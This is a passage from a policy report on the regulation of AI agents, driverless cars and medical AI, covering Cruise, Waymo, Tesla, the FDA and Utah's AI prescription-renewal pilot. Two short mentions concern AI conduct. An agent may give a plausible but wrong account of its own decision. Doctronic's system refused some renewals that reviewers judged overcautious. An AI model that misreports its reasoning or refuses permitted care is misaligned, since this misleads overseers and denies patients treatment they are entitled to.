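Supervision of an agent can also be split between regulators, a problem the AI Omnibus has partly fixed. The AI Office now supervises most systems built by the same company, or corporate group, as the underlying model, so it can examine ChatGPT's agent and the model behind it together. National authorities remain responsible in areas such as policing, border control and finance, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. They also generally supervise agents that one company builds on another's model, where the information needed for supervision is most scattered.

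*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader criticism, based on British rules for online platforms, data protection and finance as well as the AI Act. Regulators usually expect a firm to identify its risks, set up controls, watch for failures and improve the controls. They can hold the firm responsible because its staff could have foreseen the problem and done something about it.

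An agent weakens both assumptions. A bank may choose the agent's goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it, possibly in a way nobody predicted. The developer doesn't know how the bank will use the model, and the bank may never learn of the weaknesses the developer knows about. A third firm may have adapted the model in between, and some risks appear only when all the parts work together. Even afterwards, the agent may give a plausible but wrong explanation of its decision.

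Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the fact stops being an effective way to manage risk. An agent that made one bad purchase a minute would make 4,320 within New York's 72-hour reporting period and 21,600 within California's 15 days. Those laws cover much graver incidents, but the timing problem is the same. They want regulators to take a more active role and extend the rules to developers and intermediaries, according to how much each knows and controls. The bank would still bear the main responsibility. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many regulated firms, helped fund the research, although the proposal would put more duties on companies like it.

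The argument is strongest for harm that is fast and irreversible. It's weaker for an agent that makes small mistakes over months, since a regulator that finds the pattern can still prevent later ones. Penalties after the fact also influence what companies do beforehand, as Shavell's work on liability suggests, but only if the company can foresee the risk. Reed and colleagues doubt that it always can.

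### Whether regulators have enough people

Closer supervision requires specialists, and regulators have few. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its target of 140, and many of them work on research funding or other policies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Tech Policy Press that only about 35 people work on enforcement. If Mills's count is right, that is about one enforcement worker for each company that received a formal request.

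The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is hiring, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, but it pays much less than its competitors. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical staff:

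| Employer | Base salary in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

The gap between the AI Office and the British institute is the most informative, because both are public bodies. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Act doesn't explain how the AI Office should get the computing power to test frontier models. The AI Office can recover its costs from companies it finds in breach, but only after it has paid for an investigation and won.

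National authorities are further behind. EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint them, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission whom to contact, 高 reports. Germany has proposed 100 staff for its authority. The American testing centre, with a $15 million budget, has neither the money nor the legal powers of the AI Office. A government that passed Warner's testing bill without a much larger budget would probably rely on the developers' own results.

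### Whether firm rules protect large companies

Cruz's worry about startups has some basis. If documentation and audits cost $2 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion.

Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting smaller companies or lightening their duties. California and New York apply their main requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI Omnibus extended simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover. These measures answer much of the objection, but the startup in the earlier example, which could never pay for the disaster it might cause, would probably be exempt from the main requirements in both states.

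A capability threshold would cover that startup. Warner's July bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model by its high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. But somebody has to test a model to know whether it meets that definition, so the government would need to examine many harmless models as well.

Firm rules can also slow useful systems. A hospital may wait longer for a good diagnostic tool if its maker has to show that it meets standards that don't exist yet. The EU postponed its deadlines because of roughly this problem. But a lack of firm rules causes problems too. After Anthropic's models went offline, five Democratic senators, including Warner, asked the administration which standards it applied and how a company could appeal. They warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without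 notice. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that Chinese models attracted customers mainly through lower prices, but agreed that the administration's unpredictability was making the problem worse.

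## Who decides when a driverless car may operate?

Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities for several years, so regulators have far more experience with them than with software agents. A driverless car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on particular streets or in good weather. Engineers call this Level 4, on a scale from the standards body SAE International. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), contrasts Level 4 with Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which need an alert human driver who can take over at any time. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas.

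### How the United States divides the job

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. These standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none tests how well software drives. A company that adds its driving system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals needs no federal approval to put it on the road.

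A car without pedals is harder to certify because some of the standards assume a person is driving. A company can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption for a limited number of vehicles. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, won one in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

Tesla certified its own vehicle instead. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines, among other things, how far Tesla's certification relied on its own decision that some standards didn't apply to the Cybercab. In *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, Bode (2026) reports that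 Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, took the investigation as a sign that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla".

Zoox waited for permission, while Tesla carried passengers during the investigation. Tesla's Cybercab may turn out to be safe and its certification valid, but unless NHTSA imposes a serious penalty on companies that certify wrongly, self-certification favours the company that interprets the rules most permissively.

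NHTSA's main powers apply after a vehicle is on the road. It does not give driverless cars permission to operate, so it cannot withdraw that permission. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the maker must recall it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the cars often keep running in the meantime.

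States have that power and use it differently. A 2025 Texas law authorises driverless services largely on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. According to a California Assembly paper, 36 companies could test with a driver, but only Waymo had a deployment permit. A company also needs approval from a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to charge fares. The CPUC took from January to August to approve one Waymo filing, which the company had supplemented in May (CPUC, 2026).

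California tightened its rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Police can issue the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct the cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending its whole permit. Some of these rules are still being phased in.

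The federal government is loosening some rules for driverless cars and writing others. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA had begun work on eight new rules in a year, covering equipment such as brake pedals, wipers and mirrors. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. The next month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. These would fill the largest gap in the federal system, but the old standards apply until NHTSA finishes them.

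Congress has done less. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating how driverless cars perform, but the Senate never passed it. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, with the support of San Francisco's leaders (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*). The city had to seek federal help partly because California gives it little say over which robotaxis use its streets.

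### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

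Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, lawyers hired by Cruise reported that its staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that internet problems had interrupted it and nobody had pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

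The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment because it considered the cars unsafe and thought Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change what they do after a crash.

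The fines came later and were small:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension did much more damage, because Cruise couldn't carry passengers in its most important market. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never restarted its driverless service. General Motors blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the crash may not have been the only reason.

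Cruise's own staff found the problem within hours, but the regulators could see the car's data only by asking for it. NHTSA could demand reports and a recall, the CPUC could stop Cruise from charging fares, and the DMV could take the cars off the road. San Francisco officials had complained for months that robotaxis got in the way of fire crews, but the CPUC expanded Cruise's service over their objections less than two months before the crash.

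Divided oversight lets a company give each regulator a slightly different account, but in this case it also helped the DMV find out about the dragging, because another agency knew more than the DMV did. A single regulator that had accepted Cruise's first account might have taken longer to discover what was missing.

### Britain's single authorisation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives most of these jobs to the national government. A vehicle must be authorised before it may legally drive itself, and to be authorised it must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving while drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

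Each authorised vehicle must have a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. The company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. A person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A service with no one in the driver's seat needs a licensed operator. If something goes wrong, the government can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime, for senior managers as well as the company.

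| | US federal government | California | Britain under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Maker certifies the vehicle or seeks an exemption | DMV permits in three stages, plus CPUC approval for fares | Government authorises the vehicle |
| Standard for driving | None yet | Traffic law and a safety case | Safe and legal, at the level of a careful and competent driver |
| Power to stop the cars | Recall | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | Suspend or withdraw authorisation |

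In the Cruise case, a single authority under Britain's system could have demanded the video, punished the company for withholding it and stopped the cars. But a mistake by that authority would affect the whole country. There is little evidence so far of how the Act works in practice. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

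The standard will also be hard to measure. Crash databases include all drivers, even drunk ones. Waymo notes in its online safety data that a benchmark for unimpaired drivers would be valuable but is hard to build, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo has published much more safety data than its competitors. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company counts its own crashes using the reports it must send to NHTSA, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It bases that estimate on police records from the same areas and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the roughly 32% that people never report. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

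Waymo reports these reductions compared with human drivers:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

The first row implies that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have had about 58.

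A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion. In January, Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) argued that nobody knew whether autonomous vehicles were safer. Henry Liu, an expert Zipper interviewed, thought the numbers looked promising but hadn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars endanger people roughly 80% to 90% less often on many measures.

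*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent analysis published in July, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers worked at IIHS, which car insurers fund. They read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and removed those that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human figures. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they assessed, from all companies, might have been worth reporting. On this measure Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly what Waymo found with a different method.

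The two analyses differ more in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and busy neighbourhoods, which raises its estimate, whereas IIHS used police reports from the wider urban area. Waymo's injury rate was lower than the human rate in both analyses, by 90% in its own and 76% in the IIHS one.

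Waymo's cars therefore seem considerably safer than average human drivers on the streets where they operate, but how much safer depends on the measure. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That is true of serious injuries in Waymo's data, but the ratio is between five and six for all injuries in the same data, and about three for all reportable crashes in the IIHS figures.

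Both analyses also have gaps. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes from all the companies with human drivers' crashes and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injured someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo also had far fewer crashes that set off airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

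Deaths are rarer, so they are harder to study. At the human rate in the IIHS data, drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. A difference of two or three could easily be due to chance, and Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths. Its comparison also leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them.

None of this shows that other companies' cars are safe. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate. The crash reports also need to be read with care. Jang used an AI model to classify the companies' written descriptions of crashes. In 26 crashes, physical evidence pointed to the driverless car as the one that struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven. Jang suspects that the companies' wording influenced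 the model.

### School buses and closed freeways

A car can have few crashes and still make a dangerous mistake repeatedly. In 2025, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin. American drivers have to stop for these buses because children may be crossing. Austin's school district recorded the violations on its bus cameras and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined.

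In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that it said it had finished installing on 17 November. The violations continued, and NHTSA opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so a comparison of crash rates wouldn't include these incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, is also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

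Waymo's driverless cars also had problems on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports that the DMV acted because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident and that it was working with the state to resume freeway rides.

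Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November it filed two federal recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and one concerning police directing traffic. The recalls affected 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem when it filed.

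The state acted within a week of the construction incident and before the federal recalls. It also let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets, whereas its suspension of Cruise had stopped all of that company's driverless cars in California.

### Why a good safety record doesn't settle who decides

Waymo's record is a strong argument for letting its cars operate, and delaying them can do harm. If the company's estimate is right, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same distance. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled different release dates and found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

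But the safety record doesn't determine how safe is safe enough. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that the current human crash rate is an unacceptable standard. The choice of standard can determine whether a car is allowed on the road. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If, hypothetically, careful drivers had half as many, about 1.9, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would beat either standard. A competitor with a rate of 2.5 would beat the average driver but fail a British-style test based on careful drivers. Engineers can measure crash rates, but choosing which test to apply requires a value judgment. Waymo says that its crash comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

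An average can also hide who bears the risk, which may fall on children getting off a school bus rather than on passengers. Some harms don't involve a crash. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes traffic jams on the Fourth of July and cars that malfunctioned in a power cut. A stalled car that delays an ambulance may not appear in the crash statistics. One software error can also affect thousands of cars at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

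The freeway ban shows how hard the decision can be even for a careful regulator. In the states IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' reported crashes happened on freeways. If Waymo's cars are much safer there too, the ban may cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers will travel with a human driver instead. If the cars are bad at recognising closed lanes, one could kill a road worker before the average crash rate looks any worse. Waymo hasn't published a freeway crash rate that could show which risk is larger. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage, so the DMV should be able to calculate more crash rates itself.

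## Who decides when medical AI may act without a doctor?

A company in the United States can put self-driving software on the road without federal approval, but it usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that diagnoses disease. The FDA regulates products, while the states decide who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs. An AI system that acts without a doctor could fall under either kind of law, and the two can require very different amounts of evidence.

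### How the FDA reviews AI

The FDA puts medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple items such as bandages, most of which need no review. Software that helps a doctor find a tumour on a scan is usually in Class II, for moderate risk. Class III is for the riskiest devices, such as those that keep a patient alive. Companies have three main routes to market:

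| Route | Typical device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to one already on sale | It is about as safe and effective as the older device |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | It is reasonably safe and effective, given specific safeguards |
| Premarket approval | High risk | It is reasonably safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |

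By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and over nine in ten had received 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one. The company has to test its software, but it can often use stored scans instead of running a trial with patients. The older device may have reached the market the same way.

Developers also want to keep improving a model after its release, but a significant change normally needs a new review. Since December 2022, the law has allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. In the plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will retrain and test the model, and assesses the risks.

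Suppose a company's eye-screening software works with one camera. Its plan might let the company add a second camera without asking the regulator again if the updated software catches at least 85% of cases in a test on 1,000 stored images. The plan couldn't let the company turn the software into a test for a different disease, because that would change its intended use. This form of co-regulation saves time, but it relies on the company to run the test honestly and to use images similar to those of its future patients.

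### Decision support that needs no review

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describe the conditions. The software must work from medical information such as a patient's records, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also advise a health professional, who must be able to check the basis for the advice rather than rely mainly on the software. The exemption could cover a program that suggests a drug to a doctor based on a patient's chart and cites the guideline it followed, but not one that reads X-rays or advises patients directly.

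The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now doesn't plan to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. But Arnold & Porter note that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", so developers will often make that judgment first.

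The exemption assumes that a doctor will catch bad advice, but even very experienced radiologists often failed to do so in the mammogram experiment described earlier. The sepsis model from the same discussion reached hospitals without FDA review.

### The first autonomous diagnostic system

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

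Abràmoff and co-authors (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, using camera operators with no previous experience of eye photography. They compared its results with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images, and could analyse 819 participants. The system caught 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity), beating the targets of 85% and 82.5% set beforehand. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but fixing the targets in advance limited the company's freedom to choose a flattering measure.

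If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a system this accurate would catch about 87 and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable for a screening test, since a needless eye appointment does much less harm than blindness, and a missed patient should be tested again the next year.

Later research suggests that the main benefit is getting more people tested. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. But a system has to work with the photographs that a clinic can take. When Google researchers studied a different eye-screening system in Thai clinics in 2020, it rejected 21% of the images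 as too poor to grade, often because of bad lighting.

### How strong the evidence for cleared devices is

Few medical AI systems have had a trial as demanding as the one for IDx-DR. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices. For 126 of them, the companies reported only tests on data collected earlier. None of the 54 devices the researchers considered high-risk had a reported study that followed new patients.

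A later review, *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024), found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, or 43%. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. Companies may have given the FDA data that they didn't publish, so these figures don't prove that the devices are bad. But hospitals can't use that unpublished data when choosing between products.

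Good accuracy on stored scans also doesn't show that patients will live longer or avoid unnecessary treatment. The Swedish mammography trial described earlier is more useful because it compared screening with and without AI in real patients. FDA clearance has value, but for most devices it confirms only that the software resembles an older product and performs well in testing.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

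Utah has taken a different route by treating AI prescribing as medical practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a single company. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers an online AI health assistant, and the prescription renewal system went live in January 2026. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum, reports that 192 drugs are eligible. They treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't renew prescriptions for controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

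The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the system handles a renewal request. Patients verify their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The system checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

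Doctors review less as the pilot advances. In October 2026 Utah announced a further pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. It follows a similar pattern, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports:

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
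| AI prescribes and a doctor reviews afterwards | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Daily reviews for the next 500 patients |
| AI prescribes and a doctor checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Doctronic's original agreement let it advance after 250 patients in total. The state later changed this to 250 prescriptions in each drug group, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement because a good record with allergy pills is little evidence of safety with heart drugs. But 250 is still a small sample for detecting rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, since that rate would give a 5% chance of finding none.

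### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

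That means the AI recommended about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor disagreed with about 65 of them, and both doctors disagreed with 22. The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only disagreements, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, who may have been inclined to accept a recommendation they could already see. The State of Utah told the medical board in its *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

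The system also declined to renew in 28% of cases, and reviewers considered about 31% of those refusals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who were refused unnecessarily, but it could also lead to more renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

About three months after launch, the office's status report on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. This is encouraging, but doctors were still approving every renewal, so the report doesn't show how safe the system would be without them. An outside test had also found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse.

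### What doctors object to

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its members argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice that a drug has stopped working.

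The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The board is only advisory, so it couldn't stop the pilot itself. It has since formed a working group with the AI office.

Some of the doctors' concerns proved justified. Pharmacy records list the drugs a patient collected but not the patient's blood test results or a new diagnosis. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) conceded that this missing information matters most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats. The drug list was supposed to exclude medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the *Policy Memorandum* recommended that patients taking certain blood thinners have current test results on file, and that the state remove flecainide,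 a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The state removed flecainide only after the pilot had started.

The office decided against requiring full medical records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also noted that pharmacists can already give some emergency refills using only their own records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and that the company note why patients decline.

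Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to autonomous renewals altogether and says that calling software an "AI doctor" misleads patients.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Utah requires each company to carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI, or to set aside money to pay claims itself. Doctronic says it has such a policy. But the office found that the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing these protections for renewals, and its published rules now prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

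Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later stages, when that doctor may not have seen it. The state agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided how responsible the AI company is.

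Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, has asked whether the acne app is a medical device that needed FDA review. The app seems a poor fit for the decision-support exemption, since it analyses photographs of faces and will eventually prescribe before any doctor checks its advice. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, notes that a bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests current law is unclear.

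### States that forbid AI therapy

Other states have set firmer limits. An Illinois law signed in August 2025 forbids AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work, and can use a treatment plan it drafts if they review and approve it first. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A Nevada law passed the same year bars companies from offering AI systems that provide professional mental health care. Utah took a lighter approach, requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limiting what they may do with users' personal information.

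A ban protects people who may be in crisis and unable to judge a chatbot's advice well, but it can also block a treatment that works. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, researchers randomly assigned 210 adults to use it or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, much more than among those on the waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot would be safe without supervision.

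The Illinois ban exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot may be able to discuss someone's depression as long as its developer doesn't market it as a therapist.

### What patients lose by waiting

The FDA generally aims to decide on a novel device of low or moderate risk within 150 days. Its formal review of IDx-DR took about three months, although the company had spent years developing the system and working out how to test it. Adoption was slow even after authorisation, so faster approval alone wouldn't have got most people with diabetes tested. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye screening by mid-2023, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes.

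Utah argues for moving quickly because patients who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. The office cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with 125,000 American deaths a year. But people also miss doses because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug, and faster renewals would do little about those. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and includes cost in that share. The office's status report had no robust evidence of benefits because the office planned to measure most of them in later stages.

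How much evidence is needed before AI may renew a prescription without a doctor depends on the drug. A patient can usually stop using an acne cream that irritates their skin, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The office says it requires more evidence when an error would be more harmful or harder to undo. That rule is sensible, but the office's original list included flecainide. Agreement between the software and Doctronic's doctors can't show whether patients are better off. The office could learn more by randomly assigning eligible patients to AI or ordinary renewal, then comparing missed doses and hospital visits.

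## Can a company forbid military uses that the government calls lawful?

Regulators decide what carmakers and medical software companies may do. In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the US military could use its Claude models, and the government responded by declaring the company a national security risk. Two courts have since reviewed that declaration and reached opposite results.

### How the dispute began

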